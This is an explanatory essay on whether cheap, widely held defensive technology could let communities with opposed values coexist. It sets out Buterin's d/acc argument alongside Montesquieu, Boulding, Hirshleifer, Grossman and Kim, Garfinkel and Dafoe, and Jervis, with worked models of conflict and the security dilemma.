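# Defensive technology and peaceful coexistence without agreement on values

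## What the question means and where it comes from

Defensive technology is any tool that makes it easier to prevent or withstand harm than to inflict it. Examples include encryption, missile interceptors and air filters that remove viruses. Some writers hold that if such tools were cheap, effective and widely available, people with opposed ideas of the good life could live side by side without first agreeing on values or submitting to one ruler. The best-known recent version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, but parts of the idea go back at least to the eighteenth century.

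Suppose two towns sit on opposite banks of a river. One keeps a strict religious law, teaches its children only scripture, and believes that the people across the water are leading their own children to damnation. The other lets its members worship, marry and divorce as they please, and believes that the strict town is abusing its children by keeping them ignorant. Both have weapons and some money. Each also believes it has a moral reason to cross the river and stop what the other is doing, so preventing a fight is harder than it would be if they were quarrelling over fishing rights.

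### Four ways to keep the peace

The quarrel would end if one town converted the other, or if both drifted towards a third view. But persuasion can take generations, and a town that wants agreement sooner has to use force, which restarts the war.

A common ruler could also keep the peace, by disarming both towns and punishing whoever crosses first. But the ruler may then side with one town or impose a third way of life on both.

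Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. To deter its neighbours, the strict town threatens to burn their harvest if they attack. Defence means blocking an attack or withstanding it. To defend itself, the town builds a wall and stores grain for a siege.

Deterrence and defence both leave the towns free to go on despising each other, and people often confuse the two. Deterrence leads an attacker who could succeed to expect to regret it, while a good defence leads an attacker to expect to fail, or to gain too little to be worth the trouble. Deterrence therefore depends on knowing who attacked, a believable threat, and weapons that can hurt someone. The neighbours have reason to fear those weapons even if their owner never means to strike first. A defence such as a wall works even if nobody can identify the attacker. Buterin observes that someone could release an engineered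 virus without anybody learning who made it. Nobody would then know whom to retaliate against, but clean indoor air would still protect people, as it would from a natural virus.

Offensive and defensive technologies are not always easy to tell apart. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that many nuclear-armed countries have described their arsenals as defensive. An arsenal that protects its owner only through the threat of retaliation is a deterrent, whatever the owner calls it, and Buterin classes nuclear weapons as favouring offence. Nielsen's second example is harder to settle by definition. Suppose we call a technology offensive when it lets one group kill people in another country, and defensive when it lets a group save lives. A group that owns a vaccine can withhold it and let its enemies die, yet nobody would call the vaccine an offensive weapon.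 Most technologies have more than one use, so it seems safer to ask how a tool changes the difficulty of attack and protection in a given setting than to classify it as offensive or defensive.

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If the strict town spends one million on its wall and its neighbours would need five million to get past it, the balance favours defence by five to one. A world or a field is defence-favouring when protecting something costs much less than taking or destroying it.

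A community is any group, from a sect to a state or a settlement in space, that lives by its own values and that others can attack or defend as a unit. Peaceful pluralism, the outcome argued for, is the lasting coexistence of communities with opposed values, none of which is forced to adopt another's. It can fail without a war, for example if the strict town drops its law because it fears invasion.

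### Buterin's argument of 2023

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) during a dispute inside the technology industry. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress, and Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's essay as a response to it. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he adds that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and "differential". The last term refers to an older proposal in the effective altruism movement to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

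He gives two reasons why this should help people live together. One is that free government does better in places that are hard to attack. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums decide major questions, and many residents could not name the president. He credits Swiss survival partly to skilful politics and partly to the mountains. His other examples are island states, which are protected by water, and Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia whose stateless peoples James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He contrasts these with the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to cavalry. He writes that voluntary trade is easy and invasion is hard in both Switzerland and the islands.

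The essay barely explains why terrain should affect politics. Buterin offered an explanation in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, drawing on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. He said that people on an island can safely take an interest in trade and keep an open mind about foreigners, while people on the steppe learn to conquer or be conquered, an outlook that leads to harsh rule. He concluded that technology should make the rest of the world more like mountains and rivers. In this account, terrain affects politics through fear, which is easy to miss in the essay.

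This idea is old. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu contrasted the great empires of Asia's plains with Europe, where natural barriers had produced many medium-sized nations that could be governed by law. In Book Eighteen, he argued that mountain peoples keep a more moderate government because they can defend themselves easily and are hard to attack. *Montesquieu on the History and Geography of Political Liberty*, a scholarly study, identifies the exposed steppes of central Asia as one of the places he associated with servitude, so his argument overlaps closely with Buterin's.

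Montesquieu also wrote that mountain people have little to keep apart from their liberty. A conqueror may leave a poor valley alone because the passes are steep or because it has nothing worth taking, and the fact that it stayed free doesn't show which. Cheap air filters and secure software would make attacks harder without making anyone poorer. If poverty was much of the reason mountain people were left alone, Buterin's historical examples are weaker evidence about such tools than they seem.

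These cases also call for caution because Buterin picked them to illustrate a claim, and a handful of examples cannot show how often hard terrain goes with freedom. The mountains that kept foreigners out of Switzerland did not stop the cantons from fighting one another over religion. In the interview Buterin names the British Empire as an example of an open-minded island power, but the sea did not protect the peoples Britain conquered. A community that is safe at home can spend more on attacking others, so the argument works only if the weak are protected too.

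### Fewer fights over what to forbid

Buterin's other reason concerns rules and starts from an experiment with funding. Gitcoin Grants, a programme in the Ethereum community, used quadratic funding, which matches small donations and gives extra weight to projects with many supporters. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community thought harmful. Buterin noticed that donors could signal that a project was good but not that it was bad; a perfectly neutral scheme would fund both sides of a war. So for the next round he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funds, an idea many participants hated.

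He takes this as a small instance of a general problem. Groups without a central authority find it far harder to punish what they dislike than to reward what they like, and attempts to punish can end in mob justice. Even quite democratic organisations often hand such decisions to a board. He acknowledges that some people would sooner take a punch than live alongside a way of life that disgusts them. But trying to agree on which kinds of disgust justify action can be worse than putting up with "weirdos and jerks" as a downside of a free society.

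He turns to technology to address the limits of toleration. Faster vaccines give a society less reason to pursue the people who spread a disease. A more secure internet weakens the case for invading everyone's privacy to catch each hacker. Personal blocking tools and scam-detection software give people less reason to fight over censorship. Each of these tools reduces or removes the need for a political decision among people who would never agree on what to ban.

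Buterin does not claim that this works everywhere. He writes that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour, and that some technologies are hard to classify. He also separates cyber defence, where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone empties a stranger's digital wallet, from what he calls info defence, where they may disagree, as in an argument about misinformation.

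His three examples are a virus, a hacker and an abusive message, each of which reaches a person who does not want it and can shut it out. But residents of the two towns object to what happens to other people's children on the far bank, and they would still object if they blocked every message from across the river. So the argument applies much better to unwanted exposure than to moral concern for third parties.

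### Rivals to defence, and the restatement of 2025

In the 2023 essay, Buterin also considers a common ruler and a balance of power, both in connection with advanced AI. The common ruler would be an international body that alone builds the most powerful systems and might grow into a minimal world government. Buterin objects mainly that people do not trust anyone with the job. He ran nine polls on social media asking whether respondents would rather see one organisation monopolise such AI or see everyone wait ten years, and a majority chose delay in all nine. Nielsen sympathises but sees a selection effect, since people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are especially likely to dislike central control. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what other people think.

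A balance of power would spread AI among many companies and countries so that none could dominate. Buterin finds this appealing but doubts that it would last. He told 80,000 Hours that the ratios between competitors stay fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. His experience with Ethereum adds to his doubt. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only after people deliberately coordinated to reduce it.

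Buterin restated the programme in *d/acc* (January 2025) with a sharper political claim, that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He writes that decentralised and liberal institutions do best when defence is easy, and he expects a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest, when it is hard. A world that favours offence also gives someone the chance to offer protection and never step down, so fear produces the common ruler even if nobody set out to create one.

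In the restatement, Buterin also makes clear that he means defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, as opposed to the lords and castles of feudal Europe. Castles were excellent defensive technology, but they protected the lord and made the peasants outside depend on him. For Buterin, a high ratio of attack costs to defence costs is therefore not enough, and ordinary people must also be able to hold the means of protection themselves.

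He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the new virus. About 60% of people follow simple advice to wear a mask when the device beeps and to stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to shrink the outbreak without compelling the other 40%. The figures are fictional and are not evidence, but the example shows that he wants a defence to work even when a large minority refuses to cooperate.

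Buterin does not rely only on such tools. Critics in AI safety told him that dangerous AI might arrive before the defences did, and he called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In reply he discussed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, an internationally controlled means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He treats both as stopgaps, though the second would need considerable agreement between rival powers. Nielsen also worries that some technologies may be so destructive and so easy to make that people are safe only if the technologies remain unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world.

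### The argument as a chain

The argument assumes that someone builds the defensive tools. Nielsen doubts that markets will do so unaided, because safety benefits many people who never pay for it. He notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. If the tools do get built, the argument has five steps, and each needs its own test because any one could fail while the others hold. Switzerland was both hard to invade and free, but its example does not show whether declining fear connected the two, so it cannot test all five steps.

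1. Attack stops paying. When protection is cheap, an aggressor spends more than the victory is worth. This depends on the size of the prize as well as the height of the wall, and an attacker who fights for God or glory may not count costs in the usual way.
2. Fear recedes. Communities have to know that they are safe, and to believe that their neighbours' preparations are no threat. A wall can look like a shelter to those behind it and like cover for a raid to those in front of it.
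3. The motive to control others weakens. Fear is one reason to rule one's neighbours. Greed and moral outrage are others, and better protection may leave the outrage untouched.
4. Communities live differently. Once outsiders stop pressing, each can follow its own values. Whether every member of the community gets the same freedom is a separate matter, and the children of the two towns are the obvious worry.
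5. The arrangement lasts. New weapons can overturn a balance that favoured defence for centuries. Even without a war, competition could carry everyone into what Guive Assadi calls an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen.

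## When defence makes attack unprofitable

Economists have modelled the first step in the chain, that attack becomes unprofitable when protection is cheap. The communities in their models have no religion or conscience and attack only when they stand to gain. This is a hard test because peace has to hold without any goodwill, but the models also make the test easier by leaving out communities that attack for reasons other than gain.

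### Protection by distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding assumed that a country is strongest at home and loses strength steadily as its forces move away. He called the rate of loss the loss-of-strength gradient. If a country has a strength of 100 at home and loses c units of strength for each unit of distance, its strength d units away is 100 − c × d.

Now put two communities s units apart. The stronger can conquer the weaker if the strength it has left on arrival exceeds the weaker's strength at home. Both survive if

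difference in home strengths < c × s.

Suppose two communities have home strengths of 100 and 70 and lie 20 units apart. If c, the strength an attacker loses per unit of distance, is 1, the stronger community arrives with 80 and can conquer the weaker. If c is 2, it arrives with 60 and cannot. The weaker community therefore does not need to match its neighbour's strength, as long as the neighbour would lose more than the 30-unit difference on the way.

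Boulding drew this as a diagram of two countries at the ends of a line. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes how he located the point between them where their strengths are equal. When c is 2, that point lies 17.5 units from the stronger community and 2.5 from the weaker, and each side has a strength of 65 there. The weaker community dominates only a narrow strip, but that strip includes its home. When c is 1, there is no such point between them. The weaker community is outmatched even at home and would probably give in without a battle.

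In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, his review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) pointed out that one could measure distance by the cost of transport instead of in miles. A mountain range or a minefield then adds distance. Technology that made the journey costlier would have the same effect as Buterin's mountains and rivers. Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, later derived Boulding's gradient from contest theory and tested the result experimentally. The published version, *The supply side determinants of territory* (2023), distinguishes the cost of starting a conflict from the cost of escalating it. The distinction matters for defence because a high cost of starting can keep a neighbour away altogether, while a high cost of escalating may only lead it to fight on a smaller scale.

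Technology can also weaken the protection that distance gives. Military Wiki quotes Boulding in 1965 on "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile", and cites a 2007 reply by K. Webb, who argued that distance still mattered. Bases have a similar effect to longer range. If the stronger community in the example could keep its full strength at a base halfway to its neighbour, it would arrive with 80 even when c is 2, so the protection depends partly on who controls the ground in between. Demarest and colleagues report that Boulding thought stationing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way for the United States to improve its relative position than building up its total power.

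Schelling objected that the model contains no uncertainty, so it cannot represent a gamble such as Germany's attempt to defeat France quickly in 1914. It also contains only two countries, and he doubted that any two-country model could explain how the Americans won independence in the Revolutionary War. His most important objection for the question of whether attack is profitable is that Boulding never spelled out what each side gains and loses by fighting. The condition shows when a conqueror could succeed, but that conqueror may still decide that victory is not worth having.

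Schelling's example was a battle near Basel in 1444, when a Swiss force attacked the French Dauphin's invading army, which was fifteen times its size. The Swiss killed twice their own number before they were wiped out, and the Dauphin withdrew because going on would have meant losing too many men. By Boulding's condition, he could have carried on. The example also complicates the claim that mountains protected Switzerland, since a reputation for fighting to the last man helped protect it too.

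### How much a small lead is worth

Jack Hirshleifer put the gains and losses into the model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and argued that it was a spontaneous order that need not be chaotic. Each community divides its resources between production and fighting, which includes defending what it already has. The model therefore covers both the conditions for a standoff and the resources that the standoff diverts from production.

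Suppose two communities compete for a total stock of resources R, and their fighting efforts are F₁ and F₂. Hirshleifer's rule for dividing the stock is

p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)^m,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares they end up with. The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. It measures how far a lead in fighting effort turns into a lead in resources. A community that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 1.15 times the rival's share if m is 0.2, and 1.87 times if m is 0.9. Good fortifications on both sides would lower m, because an attacker who piles on more effort would gain little. But m is a different thing from the offence-defence balance. The rule gives neither side an advantage for being at home, and a low m makes extra effort less useful to defenders as well.

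To find how much equal rivals spend, let f₁ be the fraction of its resources that the first community devotes to fighting. Its effort is then f₁ × p₁ × R. Putting this into the rule, and doing the same for the second community, gives

p₁ / p₂ = (f₁ / f₂)^M, where M = m / (1 − m).

M is larger than m because resources pay for fighters, who win more resources. The first community wants the largest possible income, p₁ × (1 − f₁) × R. A small increase in f₁ raises its share at a proportional rate of M(1 − p₁) / f₁ and cuts the part left for production at a proportional rate of 1 / (1 − f₁). It does best where the two rates are equal. Equal rivals each hold half the stock, so p₁ is ½ and the condition becomes M(1 − f) / 2 = f. Solving it gives

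f = M / (2 + M) = m / (2 − m).

| Decisiveness m | Exponent M | Share spent on fighting | Left over from resources of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 11% | 89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82% | 18 |

Neither rival gains on the other in any of these cases. At m = 0.9, each uses more than four-fifths of its resources just to stay level.

The standoff also becomes fragile as m approaches 1. If one side devotes a 10% larger fraction of its resources to fighting than its rival does, it gets 1.02 times the rival's share when m is 0.2, 1.1 times when m is 0.5, and 2.36 times, or about 70% of the total, when m is 0.9. The lead grows because the land a side wins supports more fighters, who then win more land. Each round adds less than the one before when m is below 1, so the shares eventually settle, but at m = 1 each round adds as much as the last and the side with the lead ends up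 with everything.

Anarchy can also break down because people are too poor. Poor communities spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting as rich ones. Suppose a community needs 25 units to live on. At m = 0.5, a community with 100 units has 67 left after spending on fighting. One with 30 units has only 20 left, so it has to starve, leave or submit. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* gives two conditions for anarchy to last: low decisiveness and incomes above the minimum needed to survive. Without them, the system may dissolve into a hierarchy or into a formless state that Hirshleifer called "amorphy". Poverty helped to protect Montesquieu's mountain people, but in this model it makes anarchy less stable.

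The case for peaceful pluralism usually involves many communities. For N equal rivals, the same derivation shows that each spends a fraction m(N − 1) / (N − m) of its resources on fighting. At m = 0.5, this is 47% with ten communities, compared with 33% with two. The calculation assumes that all ten compete for the same stock and can all reach one another, but Boulding's gradient would often put some of them out of reach of others.

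Fighting effort can include maintaining garrisons that never go into battle. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of such models by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, lists reasons why armed rivals may prefer a settlement to open war, including the destruction war causes and dislike of an uncertain outcome. But both sides still have to pay for the arms that back such a settlement.

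The model may overstate the resources needed to keep peace because it uses Hirshleifer's ratio rule, under which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' fighting efforts. If your rival puts nothing into fighting, this rule lets you take everything with a single soldier, so complete disarmament can never last. Hirshleifer had pointed out in 1989 that this was one of two basic possibilities, and that success might instead depend on the difference between the two efforts. A community that puts nothing into fighting then still keeps part of what it has, and a peace in which neither side arms becomes possible. Which rule better fits a real conflict is an empirical question, and the figures in the table hold only for the ratio rule.

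### Separating walls from weapons

Hirshleifer's fighting effort covers both attack and defence, which makes it awkward to use in an argument about defensive technology. Grossman and Kim (1995) separated the two in *Swords or Plowshares?*. In their model, communities can buy offensive weapons to take other people's property or fortifications to protect their own. They looked for a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody buys offensive weapons and all property is fully secure.

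A simplified version shows what such a peace requires. Suppose each community has property worth K that its neighbour could seize, and pays for walls and weapons out of other income that can't be seized. Each community first spends H on walls. Its neighbour sees the walls and then decides how much to spend on weapons, G. An attack captures the fraction θG / (H + θG) of the property, where θ is the effectiveness of weapons against walls. The attack destroys a fraction β of what it captures, and the attacker keeps the rest.

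The first unit of spending on weapons brings in θ(1 − β)K / H, and each further unit brings in less. If the first unit fails to earn back its cost of 1, no larger attack pays either. Neither side arms for attack if each spends at least this much on its walls:

H ≥ θ(1 − β)K.

With property worth 100, θ at 0.25 and β at 0.2, a wall costing 20 is enough to prevent raids, so the only cost of peace is the walls.

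A community might still prefer a cheaper wall and put up with some raiding. In this version, the full wall is the best choice only if θ(1 − β) is at most one half. If θ rises to 1, the full wall costs 80 and leaves the community with 20 of its 100. It does better with a wall costing about 31. The neighbour then spends about 19 on weapons and captures 37.5, of which 30 survives the trip home. The community keeps 62.5, or about 31 after paying for the wall. So a community may not build a defence that would work, because it costs too much, and raiding becomes routine.

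The threshold of one half comes from the simplified version. Grossman and Kim used a general equilibrium model, in which spending on walls and weapons also competes with production. But the simplified version still shows how defensive technology could help. Lowering θ makes the full wall cheaper and, below the threshold, worth buying. Offensive weapons then disappear, which cannot happen under Hirshleifer's ratio rule.

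The wall has to grow in proportion to the property behind it, so a community that gets richer has to keep building. Poor neighbours are harder to deter because they give up less by raiding. If the neighbour gives up only half as much production for each unit of weapons, the wall in the first example has to cost 40 instead of 20. Greater destruction also discourages attack, since a raider gains nothing from a harvest that burns, but most people would not consider that protection.

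The walls keep the peace because the neighbour sees them before deciding whether to arm. If each side had to choose without seeing the other's choice, the peace would break down, because a community that expected no attack would save the cost of a wall, and its neighbour would then have a reason to arm. An attacker can easily see a stone wall but may find it much harder to tell how well a community has secured its computers.

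### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's can change as both sides invest more, and can even reverse. In the example of the river towns, a wall costing one million forced an attacker to spend five million, but a wall costing two million might not force the attacker to spend ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the assumption of a constant ratio in a standard definition of the offence-defence balance by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones.

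One of their two main cases is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that each unit of effort is expected to find one. Attackers put in effort A and defenders put in D, and what one side finds tells us nothing about what the other will find. Defenders fix every flaw they discover. The expected number of zero days left for the attacker is

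min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. The figures below are for a system with ten flaws.

| Effort by each side | Expected zero days | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero day, per unit of defender's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives attackers more flaws to use. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, further searching by both leaves attackers with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

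Their model of a ground invasion gives a similar result. The attacker chooses where to strike, while the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along the front. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each, and the attacker must lose twice as many troops as the defender has at a point to break through there. If each side has 1 unit in total, the attacker sends all of it against a single point defended by 0.1 units, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, 1.2 get through. With 4 each, only 0.8 get through, and with 5 each, none do.

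Garfinkel and Dafoe connect this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason France did not extend the line along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better with twice the resources on both sides. This is a conjecture about one campaign, but it illustrates how half a wall can give much less than half the protection of a complete one.

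They give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but success at any one point must count for something.

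Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose that each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and that half the missiles that get past would hit a ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Firing three interceptors at each of the hundred missiles would cut the expected hits to 0.4, but would take three hundred interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever put up a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If they are right, growth on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. They consider it plausible, though far from certain, that swarms of defensive drones could eventually saturate the air around a target.

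The result about zero days also rests on assumptions that may not hold. The simple model has a fixed number of flaws, while real developers keep adding code. Defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders benefit, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore left open whom automated searching would help in the short run. Researchers have to measure what present defences cost and what they stop.

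Protection arrives gradually, so a society following a programme such as Buterin's could spend years at levels of investment where more effort on both sides favours attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a separate reason to worry about the middle of this transition. It models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. They do worst in between, where they need heavy armaments to deter attack and the wars that break out are large.

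This would mean that a modest improvement in defence could leave states worse off if the world strongly favours offence to begin with. But the comparison may understate the harm offence does to peaceful pluralism, because even a short war with few losses can end with one community living under another's rules, which defence was supposed to prevent.

### Attackers who want more than the prize

All these models treat each community as a single decision-maker, although a ruler may start a war whose losses fall on other people. Boulding and Hirshleifer leave out mistakes about the other side's intentions, but such mistakes drive the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe. None of the worked examples includes a community that grows much faster than its neighbours.

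The most serious omission for the argument about values is the attacker who wants the other side to lose. Boulding treated this motive in a later essay. Boulding, in *Perspectives on Violence*, defines malevolence as the situation in which one party's welfare rises when it sees another worse off. The simplified version of Grossman and Kim's model can take this in. Suppose that the attacker enjoys a benefit worth v for every unit of property that its neighbour loses, on top of whatever it carries home. The wall then has to cost at least

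θ(1 − β + v)K.

In the earlier example, with θ at 0.25 and β at 0.2, the wall cost 20. If v is 1, so that the attacker values its neighbour's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, a wall that deters attack costs 45. If v is 2, it costs 70, which is more than the community would choose to spend. Destruction also discourages attack much less, because a burnt harvest still pleases an attacker who wanted the neighbour to go hungry. Better technology can compensate up to a point. With v still at 2, cutting θ to 0.1 lowers the cost of the wall from 70 to 28. Malevolence therefore raises the standard that defensive technology has to meet, but the argument still holds unless the attacker puts no limit on the value of the other side's ruin. Such an attacker would fight on however much it lost.

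Each river town believes it would be rescuing the other's children, so neither is malevolent in Boulding's sense. Zeal to rescue affects the decision to attack much as spite does, because it makes victory more valuable without adding to the plunder. But a town that wants to change how its neighbours raise their children has to defeat them and then govern them for years, so a one-night raid over the wall achieves almost nothing. An attacker who only wants to kill can count the same raid as a success. Defences with small gaps may therefore be good enough against attackers who want to change how a town lives, but still fail against those who want to kill its people.

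A defence has to make an attack fail if the attacker does not care how much they spend or lose. In Grossman and Kim's setting, as simplified here, a determined attacker can always capture something by committing enough resources. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders can make an attack fail however much effort the attacker puts in, but only by finding every flaw.

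## How defence reduces fear between rivals

A community that would much rather stay at home may still attack out of fear, unlike the raiders in the economists' models, who attack for gain. Suppose both river towns stop wanting to convert each other. The strict town cannot be sure that its neighbours have stopped, so it trains a militia. The neighbours see armed men drilling across the water and train their own militia, which the strict town takes as proof that it was right to worry.

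Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave an influential account of the security dilemma, in which the means a state uses to protect itself also threaten others. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid a coast or cut off a colony. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this only half right, because the British navy could threaten German colonies and trade.

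Leaders often fail to see how their own actions frighten rivals. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only countries planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's objection as proof that it plans to attack. But Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressor for a frightened rival. British leaders in the 1930s understood how fear could start a war, and they wrongly treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

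Fear can also lead a state to police how its neighbours live. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria had strong powers on its borders, and a revolution abroad could set off unrest at home. Its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states so that they took no "false and pernicious steps". Britain rejected the doctrine. Jervis attributes the difference to Britain's safer position, which supports the claim that communities lose a motive to control others once they feel safe. But Britain's safety came from political stability as well as from being an island. Border fortresses would have done little to reassure Metternich, because he partly feared that his own subjects might follow the example of a revolution abroad.

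Opposed values make the dilemma worse. Jervis notes that losing sovereignty is less harmful if the conqueror has a similar culture and ideology. Two towns that raised their children in the same way would have less to fear from each other than the river towns do.

### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which every hunter wants a share of the stag but may run after a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. A version with invented numbers shows what a wall can do. Each town either holds back or attacks, without knowing what the other will do, and these are the results for one of them:

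| | Neighbours hold back | Neighbours attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Town holds back** | 3 | −s |
| **Town attacks** | 2 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both towns, and s is the damage that a town suffers if it holds back and its neighbours attack. Let q be the chance that the neighbours hold back. The town can expect 3q − s(1 − q) from restraint and 2q from attacking, so restraint is the better choice if

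q ≥ s / (1 + s).

If an unprotected town has s = 9, it should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its neighbours will too. A wall that cuts s to 1 lowers that requirement to 50%. Suppose two towns are each 80% sure of the other. Without walls they both attack, although both would have preferred peace, but with walls they both stay at home. The walls reduce how much trust peace requires, without changing either town's opinion of the other.

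A very strong wall can make restraint a town's better choice whatever it thinks of its neighbours. This happens if a town that is attacked gets 1 by waiting behind its wall and 0 by marching out to meet the enemy. If q is the probability that the neighbour holds back, restraint is then worth 1 + 2q and attacking 2q, so restraint is worth more at any value of q. Jervis adds that a state which can survive a surprise attack has time to see what the other side does before responding, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

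These towns are afraid but not ambitious. Now suppose that the neighbours want so badly to rescue the strict town's children that a successful attack is worth 5 to them instead of 2. Holding back never pays for them, however much they trust the strict town, since even certain peace is worth only 3. A wall around their own town would make no difference as long as a surprise attack could still hurt them. The strict town's wall can help because it lowers the 5. If T is what the neighbours gain by attacking a town that holds back, restraint can pay only when T is below 3, and they then need

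q ≥ s / (3 − T + s).

With s = 1 for the neighbours, if T is cut to 2, they will hold back when they are at least 50% sure that the strict town will too. If the attack would fail and leave them with a loss of 1, the figure falls to 20%. Defence therefore has to stop the crusaders as well as reassure the fearful, so the cost of the wall matters again.

Repeated dealings can also restrain a crusading town. It might give up a gain of 5 today for 3 every year, starting now, if it expected an attack to end all cooperation and leave it with 0 in later years. It would hold back if it valued next year at least 40% as much as this one. But the threat of lost cooperation works only if the victim survives to carry it out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom can shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't restrain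 either of them, because killing the other removes the only person who could withhold cooperation. A defence that lets the victim survive a surprise attack restores the threat.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis distinguishes two questions about the offence-defence balance. The first is how much each side must spend to offset the other. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

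An arms race dies out if each side can offset its rival's new forces with a smaller number of its own. Suppose that one town adds 100 soldiers and a neighbouring town needs only 50 more to feel as safe as before. The first town responds with 25, the second with about 12, and the race ends after they have added roughly 133 and 67 in total. If each had to answer every 100 soldiers with 120, the race would keep growing. The advantage of striking first matters more in a crisis, because it gives both sides a reason to attack quickly.

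A balance that favours defence eases the security dilemma but does not remove it, because some of the soldiers who defend a state could also attack its neighbours. Jervis therefore adds a second variable, whether other states can tell when a state is arming for defence rather than attack. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
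|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Even peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but careful states can manage it |
| **Defensive arms look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states get warning of it | States can be safe without alarming anyone |

A world where attacking is easier than defending, and where states cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones, resembles Europe before 1914. Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to a world where defending is easier but the forces are still hard to tell apart, since the armies that supported forts could also invade. A peaceful programme of defensive technology aims for a world where defending is easier and states can tell the two kinds of forces apart.

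Mobility is a rough test of whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. A committee of military experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars proposed that weapons unable to move under their own power could serve only to defend a state's territory. Forts fit this description, and Jervis adds warning systems and Russia's broad railway gauge, which slowed invaders travelling by train. Militias can also be defensive if they will fight only on their own soil.

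Even an immobile defence can support an attack elsewhere. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to finishing Germany's western fortifications, because the countries of central Europe would then realise that France could not help them. Egypt's air defences covered its attack on Israel in 1973. Some theorists also think it is hopeless to infer a state's intentions from its choice of arms, because an aggressor has an incentive to mislead (Blagden, 2021, *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*).

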